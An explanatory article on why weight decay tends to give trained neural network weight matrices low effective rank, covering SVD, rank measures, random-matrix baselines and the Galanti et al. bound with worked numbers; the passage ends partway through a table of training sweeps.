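# Weight decay and low effective rank in trained neural network weight matrices

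## What are weight decay, singular values and rank?

Weight decay is a routine part of training neural networks. It shrinks each of the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, by a small fraction at every training step, in addition to the change computed from the data. The weights are arranged in large matrices, and after training many of these matrices have most of their strength in a few directions, so they are close to matrices of much lower rank. Stronger weight decay usually concentrates their strength further. Researchers care about this partly because a nearly low-rank matrix takes less memory to store and less computation to apply, and partly because some suspect that low rank is associated with good performance on new data.

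### Layers, gradients and the decay step

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network is a chain of such layers. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter over an image, also fit this description, because the filter can be written as a matrix that multiplies each patch of the image (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022, *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*).

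Training adjusts W to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient G is a matrix of the same shape as W, and each of its entries is the rate at which the loss changes with the corresponding weight. Computing G over all the examples at every step would cost too much, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of B examples, averages their gradients, and takes a step against the result:

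W ← W − ηG

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. To add weight decay, one adds an L2 penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the decay coefficient. The derivative of (λ/2)w² is λw, so the step becomes

W ← W − η(G + λW) = (1 − ηλ)W − ηG

Each step multiplies the whole matrix by a number slightly below one, then adds the usual gradient update from the data. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the multiplication shrinks each weight by one part in 20,000 per step, so a weight with no gradient from the data would lose half its size in about 14,000 steps. Conventions for the penalty differ. Galanti and colleagues leave out the ½, so their coefficient of 0.001 corresponds to λ = 0.002 here.

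Under plain SGD it makes no difference whether one penalises the loss or shrinks the weights directly. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that the equivalence breaks for optimisers that rescale the gradient differently for each weight. The most popular of these is Adam, which keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each weight in proportion to m/√v. If the penalty goes into the loss, its gradient λW passes through the same division, and weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. (Momentum, the averaging in m, is already enough to break the exact equivalence, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out.) Loshchilov and Hutter's remedy, AdamW, keeps the shrinkage out of the division:

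W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η·m/(√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and all operations on m and v are entry by entry. This is decoupled weight decay. On two image datasets, it gave Adam about 15% lower test error than the L2 version. It has since become the standard for language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default there.

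### What decay was for

The original motive for weight decay was to improve performance on new data. A network can reach zero error on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers care about its average error over all the new examples it might be given. The generalisation gap is the difference between that error and the error on the training data. Nobody can compute the error on new data exactly, so researchers estimate it on a held-out test set. The gap alone doesn't measure quality, because a classifier that is wrong on 60% of both training and new examples has a gap of zero. At the other extreme, a network that memorises random labels for ten equally common classes has no training error but is wrong on about 90% of new examples, a gap of about 90 percentage points.

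Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, gave the classic explanation of why decay helps. They analysed a linear network with a single output, trained on examples from a "teacher" network with fixed weights. If the examples are too few to determine the weights, infinitely many settings fit them perfectly, and a very small decay selects the smallest one. If the teacher's answers contain noise, a decay of the right size also stops the network from fitting some of that noise. The best λ in their model is the variance of the noise divided by the average squared size of the teacher's weights. They also tested decay on NetTalk, a task of pronouncing English text, with a network of about 8,400 weights. Decay clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 unseen words.

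Weight decay now serves a somewhat different purpose. Large language models are often trained with only one pass over their data, which leaves less room for memorisation, and Han and colleagues describe weight decay in that setting as mainly keeping optimisation stable. Low rank is an unintended side effect of weight decay and has to be explained from the update rule.

### Singular values and rank

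Every matrix, whatever its shape, has a singular value decomposition (SVD):

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …, with σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0

The v_i are perpendicular input directions of length one, and the u_i are perpendicular output directions of length one. The matrix W maps each v_i to u_i scaled by σ_i, the singular value. It maps the unit sphere of inputs onto an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The list of singular values from largest to smallest is called the spectrum.

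The 2×2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends the input (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is 6.71 times as long, and the input (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is 2.24 times as long. Because the two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, these are the singular directions, and the stretch factors are the singular values σ_1 = √45 ≈ 6.71 and σ_2 = √5 ≈ 2.24. The matrix is the sum of a strong part with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) and a weak part with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

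The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The example has rank 2. Its strong part alone has rank 1, since all its outputs lie along the single direction (1, 3). Exact rank is sensitive to tiny changes, and changing one 4.5 in the strong part to 4.5001 brings the rank back to 2. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of deep learning based on the spectra of layers, notes that well-trained rectangular layers generally have no zero singular values, so they have full rank. When people say that a neural network's weight matrices have low rank, they nearly always mean low effective rank, which is the number of directions that hold all but a small chosen share of a matrix's strength.

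Three ways of measuring the overall size of a matrix recur in this subject, and each is a function of the singular values alone.

| Norm | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | square root of the summed squares of the singular values | √50 ≈ 7.07 |
| Spectral | the largest singular value | 6.71 |
| Nuclear | the sum of the singular values | 8.94 |

The Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50. The L2 penalty on the weights is therefore also a penalty on the sum of the squared singular values, which is called the energy. In the example, the first direction accounts for 45 of the 50 units of energy and the second for 5, or 10%.

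Keeping the r largest terms of the SVD of W and dropping the rest gives a rank-r matrix as close to W as possible. This is the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. *The Eckart–Young–Mirsky Theorem* (Shiozaki, 2026) proves it for the Frobenius and spectral norms, and it holds for every norm that, like the three above, is unchanged by rotating the inputs or outputs. The squared Frobenius error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values, and the spectral error is the largest dropped singular value. In the example, no rank-1 matrix is closer to W than the strong part, which has a squared error of 5.

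The spectral norm case follows from counting dimensions. A matrix B with n inputs and rank r gives zero for every input in a space of dimension at least n − r. The r + 1 strongest input directions of W span a space of dimension r + 1. These dimensions add up to more than n, so the two spaces share at least one direction. Along it, B gives zero and W stretches by at least σ_{r+1}, so W − B has a spectral norm of at least σ_{r+1}. Truncating the SVD of W to rank r achieves exactly this value.

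Low-rank matrices can be compressed. An m×n matrix holds mn numbers, but a rank-r matrix can be stored as two thin factors with only r(m + n) numbers. For a 1,000×1,000 layer at rank 100, that means 200,000 numbers instead of a million. The theorem is only about the distance between matrices. It does not guarantee that the network's predictions will stay close to the original ones, because a direction with a small singular value can still matter if the layer's inputs are large along it.

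### The spectrum before training

A layer's weights start out random. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) mentions the common Glorot uniform scheme, which draws each entry independently from an interval around zero. The entries of an N×M matrix usually have variance g/N, where g is a constant of order one, so that the singular values neither explode nor vanish as layers get wider.

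Random entries do not give a random-looking spectrum. In 1967 the mathematicians Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed that for large matrices with independent entries of equal variance, the histogram of squared singular values settles onto a fixed curve, which depends only on the variance and the shape. Write c = M/N and suppose c is at most 1. The density of a squared singular value x is then

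p(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πgc·x), for x between x₋ = g(1 − √c)² and x₊ = g(1 + √c)²

and zero elsewhere. The largest singular value is therefore close to √g(1 + √c), the figure that *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) uses for fresh layers. With g = 1, a layer with four times as many rows as columns has all its singular values between about 0.5 and 1.5. In a square layer they run from 0 to 2.

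A random layer is therefore far from low rank. Integrating the curve for a square layer shows that the strongest tenth of the directions hold about 31% of the energy, and the strongest half hold about 90%. If a trained square layer keeps 90% of its energy in a twentieth of its directions, it acquired that shape during training.

The law has sharp edges, which makes it a useful reference for trained matrices. During training, some singular values move beyond the upper edge, x₊, and a common interpretation treats these as learned signal and the values still inside the edges as leftover noise. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* uses this split as a modelling device without claiming that it is literally true, which seems the right level of confidence. Some trained layers have no clean boundary, and their large singular values thin out gradually in what researchers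 call a heavy-tailed spectrum.

### Why decay alone cannot lower the rank

Without the gradient term, the update W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηG multiplies every singular value of W by 1 − ηλ and leaves the singular directions unchanged. After n steps, each singular value has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, so any measure that depends only on their relative sizes stays the same. For example, when decay has halved the matrix in the 2×2 example, its singular values are 3.35 and 1.12 and its energy is 12.5, but the second direction still holds 10% of that energy and the rank is still 2.

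Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, make the point by contrast. Ordinary decay treats the matrix as one long vector. Their alternative subtracts a fixed amount from each singular value, which costs the small ones proportionally more. Subtract 1 from both values in the example and they become 5.71 and 1.24, and the weaker direction's share of the energy falls from 10% to about 4.5%. Ordinary decay has no such preference, and neither does the penalty behind it. A matrix with singular values 7.07 and 0 has the same energy as one with 5 and 5, so the L2 penalty is the same for both, although the first has rank 1 and the second has rank 2. (All of this holds for SGD and AdamW. Adam with an L2 penalty in the loss shrinks entries unequally, so there even the decay term by itself can distort the spectrum.)

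Weight decay can shrink every singular value by the same factor even when the loss gradient also acts on the weights. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, consider a single matrix W fitted by least squares to data whose inputs are equally strong in every direction. Without decay, the best fit is some matrix S. With decay, the gradient of the loss plus penalty is W − S + λW, which is zero at W = S/(1 + λ). Every singular value of S is divided by 1 + λ, so the rank of the solution does not depend on λ.

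Weight decay shrinks some directions more than others when the inputs are unequal. In Krogh and Hertz's linear network, the weight along an input direction of strength A settles at A/(A + λ) times the teacher's weight. With λ = 0.1, a direction with A = 1 keeps 91% of the teacher's weight, one with A = 0.1 keeps half, and one that never occurs in the data decays to zero. The same formula applies to each row of a weight matrix in a linear layer. If the inputs span only k directions, the gradients don't maintain weights along any others, so decay eventually brings the matrix down to rank k or below.

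Kobayashi and colleagues show that the solution W to their least-squares problem does lose rank as λ grows when W is the product of two matrices that both decay, as in every attention layer. Since decay by itself doesn't favor low rank, any low-rank effect must come from how it combines with the gradients or with the way layers multiply each other.

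## How is effective rank measured?

Testing whether weight decay lowers a layer's effective rank requires reducing the layer's spectrum to a single number. Researchers do this in at least six ways, which can give results anywhere from 2 to 100 for the same 100×100 matrix. Energy is the best measure to start with because it is exactly related to approximation error.

### Relative tail energy

Suppose one keeps the r largest singular values of a matrix W and drops the rest. The relative tail energy is the share of the energy that this throws away:

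τ_r = (σ_{r+1}² + σ_{r+2}² + …) / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

τ_r starts at 1 for r = 0 and falls to zero when r reaches the exact rank. For the earlier 2×2 example matrix, τ_1 = 0.1.

The best rank-r approximation is the truncated SVD, W_r, and its squared Frobenius error is the sum of the dropped σ_i². Dividing by ‖W‖², the total energy, and taking the square root gives

‖W − W_r‖ / ‖W‖ = √τ_r

√τ_r is the relative error of the best rank-r approximation. The effective rank R_ε is the smallest r for which τ_r is at most ε. For example, R_0.1 is the number of directions needed to hold 90% of the energy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network II*, treat the energy shares as a probability distribution over the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, which makes R_ε a quantile of that distribution, like a 90th percentile.

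The relative Frobenius error is the square root of the fraction of energy discarded, so an approximation that keeps 90% of the energy still has an error of √0.1, or about 32%. An error of 10% requires keeping 99% of the energy. A theorem that puts a layer within a relative Frobenius distance of 0.1 of some rank-r matrix therefore bounds R_0.01, and one can't compare its r directly with a measured R_0.1.

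### Choosing ε

The choice of ε can change a matrix's effective rank from one to almost full rank. A 100×100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has an energy of 100 + 99 = 199. For R_0.1, the tail may contain at most 19.9 units of energy, so 19 of the weak directions (those with singular value 1) can be dropped, and R_0.1 = 81. At ε = 0.5, all 99 weak directions can be dropped because together they hold 49.7% of the energy, so R_0.5 = 1. At ε = 0.01, only one can be dropped, so R_0.01 = 99.

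No value of ε is a natural choice. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026), which applies the same measure to data from simulated networks, calls any choice arbitrary and also reports two measures that need no threshold. How much the choice matters depends on the spectrum. If the direction at the cutoff holds a share p of the energy, a small change δ in ε changes R_ε by about δ/p. If a matrix has ten strong directions and almost no energy in the rest, R_ε is 10 for a wide range of ε. If the cutoff falls in a long flat tail, p is tiny, so even a small change in ε can change R_ε a lot.

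With r = R_ε, Liu and colleagues define a margin as the smaller of ε − τ_r and τ_{r−1} − ε. They prove that if a layer's tail energies differ from those of a fitted power law by less than the margin at every position, the layer and the power law have the same R_ε. The argument works for any two spectra. In the example, τ_81 = 0.0955 and τ_80 = 0.1005, so the margin is only 0.0005. A difference of one or two in R_ε between training runs is therefore not meaningful. It's better to report R_ε at two or three values of ε, or to plot τ_r against r.

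### Five other measures

To compute the **threshold count**, Galanti and colleagues divide each matrix by its largest singular value and count the singular values that remain above a cutoff, 10⁻³ by default. In the example, all 100 pass. This is the closest of the measures to exact rank, and it gives the number of directions that are not negligible next to the strongest one.

A low count at this cutoff is strong evidence of low effective rank, because each uncounted direction has less than a millionth of the energy of the strongest. In a layer with up to 1,000 singular values, the uncounted directions together hold less than 0.1% of the energy. A high count is only weak evidence against low effective rank, since a matrix with 99% of its energy in one direction can still have every direction counted. These counts are not comparable with those for VGG-16, an image classifier, for which the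 same researchers used a cutoff of 4·10⁻². Five hundred directions just under that cutoff could together hold 80% as much energy as the strongest direction.

**95% pseudo-rank.** Kobayashi and colleagues find the smallest k for which the k largest singular values add up to at least 95% of the sum of all n singular values, and report k/n. They sum σ_i, not σ_i². In the example the sum is 109, and 95% of it is 103.55. The strong direction contributes 10, so 94 weak ones are also needed, which makes k 95 and the pseudo-rank 0.95. The tail has much more weight than it would with squared values, because the strong direction has 50% of the energy but only 9% of the sum. The measure suits their purpose because they study a penalty on the sum of the singular values.

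**Entropy rank** is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to sum to one. It equals exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i), where q_i = σ_i / Σσ_j. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy rank is exactly k. In the example, q_1 is 0.092 and each of the others is 0.0092, so the entropy is 4.48 and the entropy rank is e^4.48 ≈ 88. Entropy rank measures how evenly strength is spread over the whole spectrum and requires no threshold.

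The **stable rank** is the energy divided by σ_1², here 199/100 = 1.99. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, points out that it always lies between 1 and the exact rank and, unlike a count, changes continuously with the matrix. It equals 1/(1 − τ_1), so it depends only on the strongest direction's share of the energy. The r strongest directions can hold at most r/(stable rank) of the energy, so R_ε is at least (1 − ε) times the stable rank. A high stable rank therefore rules out a low effective rank, but the example shows that a low stable rank does not guarantee a low effective rank.

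The **participation ratio** is (Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴, which for the example is 199²/10,099 ≈ 3.9. It also equals n/(1 + s²/μ²), where μ and s² are the mean and variance of the n squared singular values. The ratio is n when these squared values are all the same and falls as they become more uneven.

### Why they disagree

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, explains most of the disagreement with one formula. Let p_i be the share of the energy in direction i, and define

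R_α = (Σ p_i^α)^{1/(1−α)}

R_α counts the nonzero singular values at α = 0, equals the participation ratio at α = 2, and approaches the stable rank as α goes to infinity. A higher α gives the strongest directions more influence on R_α, because raising the shares to a high power makes the small ones negligible next to the large ones. For a fixed matrix, R_α never increases as α rises. The entropy rank and R_ε don't belong to this family. Their values fall between the threshold count and the participation ratio for the weight changes that Altaf measured after fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model).

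The entropy rank is always at least as large as the stable rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025) also notes. Each ratio σ_i/σ_1 is at most one, so squaring it can't make it larger. The stable rank Σ(σ_i/σ_1)² is therefore at most Σσ_i/σ_1 = 1/q_1, where q_1 = σ_1/Σσ_i. The entropy rank, which is the exponential of the entropy, is at least 1/q_1.

A matrix can have a stable rank of 2 and an entropy rank of 88 if it has one dominant direction and many weak ones that add up. The better measure depends on its purpose. Andriianov and colleagues chose entropy rank to predict how far they could truncate each layer of their language models. Stable rank gave them no usable cutoff because it can stay near one while many other directions are active. Xu wanted to predict how much accuracy whole models lose under compression, and found the average stable rank useful when multiplied by the fraction of parameters kept.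 R_ε is the most direct measure for the claim that most of a layer's strength is in a few directions, because it gives a number for both "most" and "a few".

Papers use "effective rank" for different measures. Andriianov and colleagues use it for the entropy rank, and *Differential Functionalism* (2026) for the participation ratio. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a thesis with many measurements of weight decay and rank, uses it for the entropy itself, without the exponential, divided by the number of singular values. With this measure, a perfectly flat spectrum scores ln(100)/100 = 0.046 with 100 singular values but 0.007 with 1,000, although both matrices are as far from low rank as possible. A fall over time within one layer still means that its spectrum is becoming more concentrated, but comparisons between layers of different widths mostly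 reflect the widths.

### What a random matrix scores

A measured rank needs to be compared with the value the same measure gives for an untrained, random matrix. For R_ε, this baseline can be calculated from the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a large square random matrix, scaled so that the average squared singular value is 1, the density of a squared singular value x is √(x(4 − x))/(2πx) between 0 and 4.

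A direction with squared singular value x contributes energy x, so the energy density is x times this:

x·p(x) = √(x(4 − x)) / (2π)

The x in the denominator has cancelled, and what remains is a half-circle of radius 2 centred at x = 2. Finding R_0.1 means finding the cutoff that leaves 10% of the half-circle's area on its left, then counting the directions to its right. Write the cutoff as x = 2 − 2cos α, with α between 0 and π. Integrating both densities from zero up to the cutoff gives

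- energy below the cutoff: (α − sin α cos α)/π
- directions below the cutoff: (α + sin α)/π

Setting the energy to 0.1 gives α ≈ 0.813 and a cutoff of x ≈ 0.63. The share of directions below the cutoff is (0.813 + 0.727)/π ≈ 0.49. The other 51% hold 90% of the energy, so R_0.1 is about 51% of full size before any training. The same two formulas give 61% for R_0.05 and 77% for R_0.01. A trained square layer with 90% of its energy in half of its directions therefore has about the same R_0.1 as its random starting weights.

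The same law gives baselines for the other measures. The table compares them with the example matrix's values, with the random matrix also scaled to 100 directions.

| Measure | One singular value of 10, 99 of 1 | Random square matrix | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (10⁻³) | 100 | 100 | How many directions are not negligible beside the strongest? |
| 95% pseudo-rank, as a count | 95 | 77 | How many directions make up nearly all of the nuclear norm? |
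| Entropy rank | 88 | 81 | How evenly is strength spread over the whole spectrum? |
| R_0.1 | 81 | 51 | What rank approximates the matrix to within 32%? |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 50 | How uneven are the energies? |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 25 | How far does the strongest direction dominate? |

The example is far more concentrated than noise by stable rank but less concentrated by R_0.1, because its 99 equal singular values form a flatter tail than random entries produce. Both results are correct, and reporting only one would mislead readers.

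Real layers show a milder version of the same pattern. Altaf measured 168 weight matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, using the difference between two random initialisations of the model as noise. On average, the pretrained weights were 2% below noise by threshold count (with a cutoff of 10⁻²), 9% by entropy rank, 18% by R_0.1 and 59% by stable rank. They therefore have a few dominant singular values, followed by a long tail that most measures barely distinguish from noise. Altaf mainly studies how fine-tuning changes the weights. By threshold count, that change had 97% of full rank, and Altaf at first concluded that it was close to noise. But noise scored 99.6%, and by stable rank the change was 4.5 times more concentrated than noise.

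The effective rank of a random matrix depends on its shape. In Altaf's model, noise has an average R_0.1 of 72% of full size, well above the 51% for a square matrix, because many of the layers are not square. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives about 76% for a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns. The stable rank of a random m×n matrix is close to mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of full size for a square matrix and 44% for the four-to-one shape. Full size means the smaller of m and n, since a rectangular matrix has no more singular values than that. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude any zero singular values that come from padding a matrix to make it square.

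The safest baseline is the same layer, measured in the same way at initialisation, because some initialisation schemes don't draw independent entries. Orthogonal initialisation, for example, makes all singular values equal, so R_0.1 starts at 90% of full size. Products of matrices also need their own baseline, because the product of two independent random matrices has a more uneven spectrum than either factor. For square factors, the participation ratio falls from a half of full size to a third. Kobayashi and colleagues measure products of two weight matrices inside attention layers, but they avoid this problem by comparing models trained with decay to models trained without it.

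Falling below the noise baseline is only a first test. Altaf found that the difference between two unrelated trained models also passes it easily, with a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise. A network can also change while its rank stays nearly the same. A random perturbation of the weights cut one model's accuracy on school-level maths problems from 60% to 5% but barely changed the entropy rank of its weights.

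### Convolutions and averages

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, indexed by output channel, input channel, and height and width within the filter. Singular values need a matrix, so one has to flatten the array first. Galanti and colleagues give each output channel a row and write all its filter weights along that row. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 filters becomes a 64×576 matrix with 64 singular values. This is the matrix that multiplies each image patch, and Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, describe the same reshaping as standard for Muon, an optimiser that works on whole matrices. (Its singular values are not those of the convolution as a map on the whole image, because the patches overlap.)

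How the weights are flattened into a matrix affects the measured rank. With random weights, the 64×576 matrix has an R_0.1 of about 53 out of 64, or 82%. The same 36,864 numbers arranged as a 192×192 matrix have an R_0.1 of about 98 out of 192, or 51%. Percentages from papers that flatten differently are therefore not comparable.

Most papers then average over layers, but with different weights. Galanti and colleagues take the plain average of the counts. Andriianov and colleagues weight each matrix by its smaller dimension and leave out the token embeddings and the output layer. Xu tried several averages and chose to weight each matrix by its number of entries because that average correlated best with the damage from compression. This is a reasonable way to choose a predictor, but it doesn't show that the average best describes a typical layer.

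A network-wide average of effective rank can depend heavily on how the layers are weighted. For example, a network might have two square layers, one 100 wide with R_0.1 = 90 and one 1,000 wide with R_0.1 = 100. These values are 90% and 10% of the layers' widths, and the plain average of the two percentages is 50%. Weighting by dimension gives 17%, and weighting by number of entries gives 11%. A network-wide average can also fall because one wide layer collapsed while the others did not change. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* avoids this by plotting every weight matrix separately over the course of training.

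## How does weight decay limit the rank that SGD builds up?

In the most general explanation of low effective rank, each SGD step adds a low-rank matrix to the weights, and weight decay shrinks that matrix a little at every later step. Old additions fade, so the weights are mostly a sum of recent low-rank matrices. Galanti and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem that holds for any data and almost any architecture. The mechanism is real, but in ordinary training the theorem's upper bound on the rank is thousands of times larger than the layers' dimensions.

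### One example gives a gradient of rank one

For a single training example, a fully connected layer takes an input vector x and computes z = Wx. Let g be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of z. The weight W_ij affects the loss only through the term W_ij·x_j in z_i, so the derivative of the loss with respect to W_ij is g_i·x_j. The gradient with respect to W is therefore the outer product gxᵀ. With x = (1, 2) and g = (3, −1), its rows are (3, 6) and (−1, −2). Every row is a multiple of x, so the gradient has rank one however large the layer is.

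A batch gradient is the average of B matrices, each of rank at most one. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so the batch gradient has rank at most B.

In a convolutional layer, each image patch that W multiplies contributes one outer product to the gradient. If there are m patches, the gradient for one example has rank at most m, and the gradient for a batch of B examples has rank at most mB. A filter that visits every position of a 32×32 image has m = 1,024. For a fully connected layer, m = 1.

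Low-rank steps add up, so a layer stays near low rank only if something removes the old ones. Gurung and Campbell (2026), in *Bi-Phase Training*, trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and tracked the rank of the total change in the second layer's weights since the start. After one SGD step, the rank followed the batch-size limit. With 16 examples per batch, the change reached full rank within a few steps, and by the end of training its rank was close to full for every batch size.

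### Decay fades the old steps

The SGD update is W_T = (1 − ηλ)W_{T−1} − ηG_{T−1}. Substituting the same formula for W_{T−1} gives

W_T = (1 − ηλ)²W_{T−2} − η[G_{T−1} + (1 − ηλ)G_{T−2}]

and after n substitutions

W_T = (1 − ηλ)ⁿW_{T−n} − η[G_{T−1} + (1 − ηλ)G_{T−2} + … + (1 − ηλ)ⁿ⁻¹G_{T−n}]

The second term, call it U, is a sum of n batch gradients, so its rank is at most mBn. The first term is the old matrix after n steps of shrinking. This is an exact identity, and it holds for every n. The distance from W_T to U is the size of the first term, so W_T lies within (1 − ηλ)ⁿ‖W_{T−n}‖ of a matrix of rank at most mBn. Dividing by ‖W_T‖ gives the relative distance:

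(1 − ηλ)ⁿ · ‖W_{T−n}‖/‖W_T‖

A larger n makes the first factor smaller but allows a higher rank. To choose n, Galanti and colleagues assume that the ratio of the layer's norms at consecutive steps tends to 1. Over any fixed number of steps, the ratio ‖W_{T−n}‖/‖W_T‖ then also tends to 1, so late in training it is below 2. Since (1 − ηλ)ⁿ is at most e^(−ηλn), taking n = log(2/δ)/(ηλ) makes the relative distance at most δ. The theorem follows: late in training, the normalised matrix W_T/‖W_T‖ lies within δ of a matrix of rank at most

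r = mB·log(2/δ)/(ηλ)

The logarithm is natural, and the formula omits rounding n up to a whole number. The result holds for any matrix norm. In the Frobenius norm, it gives τ_r ≤ δ², or equivalently R_ε ≤ r for ε = δ².

According to the paper's abstract, the analysis does not rely on assumptions about convergence. The theorem does need the norm to settle, as *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) notes, although the weights themselves may keep moving. If the gradients vanish and only decay acts, the norm ratio never tends to 1, and the relative distance above equals 1 for every n. The theorem does not apply in this case, which is correct because decay alone cannot lower the effective rank. When the norm has settled, new gradients keep replacing the weight that decay removes, and this replacement pushes out the old matrix.

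### The bound in numbers

Galanti and colleagues tested the bound on a network with two hidden layers of 10,000 units each, trained on CIFAR-10 with B = 6, η = 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 8·10⁻³, which is λ = 0.016 in the notation used here. With these values ηλ = 0.0016, so a gradient's contribution to the weights shrinks to 37% of its original size after 625 steps. For δ = 0.3, n is about 1,190 steps, and with six examples per step the bound is about 7,100. For δ = 0.1 the bound is about 11,200, which exceeds the layer's width and so does not restrict the rank.

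They call the bound "generally loose, but not trivial", since it stays the same however wide the network is. But being below the full width is a weak test. For R_0.1 the bound is about 6,900, and a random 10,000×10,000 matrix has an R_0.1 of only about 5,100. The theorem therefore permits this layer to end training further from low rank than it began. (The network's other matrices are smaller. The first has at most 3,072 singular values, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the bound doesn't restrict it.)

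The bound can easily be tightened once the norm has settled. The 2 inside the logarithm allows for the norm halving over the last n steps, and any number slightly above 1 can then replace it. This lowers the bound on R_0.1 to about 4,300, a little below the random value. At δ = 0.1 the tightened bound is about 8,600, still above the 7,700 directions that a random matrix would need.

Most training runs use larger batches and weaker decay:

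| Setting | Steps for a gradient to fade to 37% | Bound at δ = 0.3 | Bound at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,000-wide network (B = 6, η = 0.1, λ = 0.016) | 625 | 7,100 | 11,200 |
| Strong decay in the ResNet-18 sweep (B = 8, η = 1.5, λ = 0.012) | 56 | 840·m | 1,330·m |
| Ordinary settings (B = 128, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005) | 20,000 | 4.9 million·m | 7.7 million·m |

The widest layers of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, have 512 output channels, so none of its matrices has more than 512 singular values. Even the middle row, with m = 1 and an unusually high learning rate, gives a bound above 512. With ordinary settings, a fully connected layer would need more than 7.7 million inputs and as many outputs before the theorem guaranteed that it was within 10% of a lower-rank matrix. In *SGD and Weight Decay Provably Induce a Low-Rank Bias*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2023) concede that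 the bound may be large for small or medium networks but say it is meaningful for very wide ones. *Neural Rank Collapse* argues that the result becomes trivial when the batch size is comparable with the number of parameters. In practice it becomes trivial much sooner, once mB/(ηλ) exceeds the smaller side of the matrix.

### Why the true rank can be so much lower

Sharpening this argument would not improve the bound much, because the bound is nearly exact in one case. Suppose that every example's gradient has the same size and is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A gradient from j steps ago contributes energy in proportion to (1 − ηλ)^(2j), so keeping the latest n steps leaves a relative tail energy of (1 − ηλ)^(2n). For a fully connected layer, R_ε is then about B·log(1/ε)/(2ηλ), which is the tightened bound.

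A layer with 512 singular values has rank at most 512. With ordinary settings, its weights still contain 2.56 million example gradients from the last 20,000 steps, each at more than a third of its original strength. If these gradients pointed in independent random directions, their sum would look like a random matrix, with a spectrum close to the Marchenko–Pastur law and no low effective rank. So when a layer of ordinary size does have low effective rank, the reason must be that its gradients repeat the same few directions. Counting gradients can't show whether they repeat, because that depends on the data, the loss and how the layers interact, which the theorem deliberately leaves out.

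*the secret low rank bias of regularized sgd* (2026), a blog post that restates the argument, is fairly careful here. It says that the argument doesn't imply that every trained layer must be low rank and doesn't override the influence of architecture, normalisation or data. But it goes on to estimate the effective rank as B·log(1/ε)/(ηλ), and an upper bound this large is a poor estimate of anything. (In the post's own notation the formula is also twice as large as it should be, because a factor of 2 goes missing.)

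### What the sweeps found

The theorem suggests that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay should all lower the rank. Galanti and colleagues checked this by training image classifiers using SGD without momentum, changing one setting at a time. They measured the average threshold count across layers after every pass over the training data. The small vision transformer in the table splits an image into 4×4 patches and processes them as a sequence. The λ values are converted to the convention used here.

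| Network | What varied | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | η from 0.001 to 2 | λ = 0.001, with B = 4, 8 or 16 |
| ResNet-18 | λ from 0 to 0.012 | η = 1.5, with B = 8, 16 or 32 |
| VGG-16 | λ from 0 to 0.012 | η = 0.1, with B from 4 to 32 |
| Ten hidden layers of 100 units | B from 4 to 128 | λ = 0.001, with η from 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Small vision transformer | B from 2 to 128 | λ = 0.001, with η from 0.004 to 0.04 |
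| Small vision transformer | λ from 0 to 0.01 | η = 0.04, with B from 16 to 128 |

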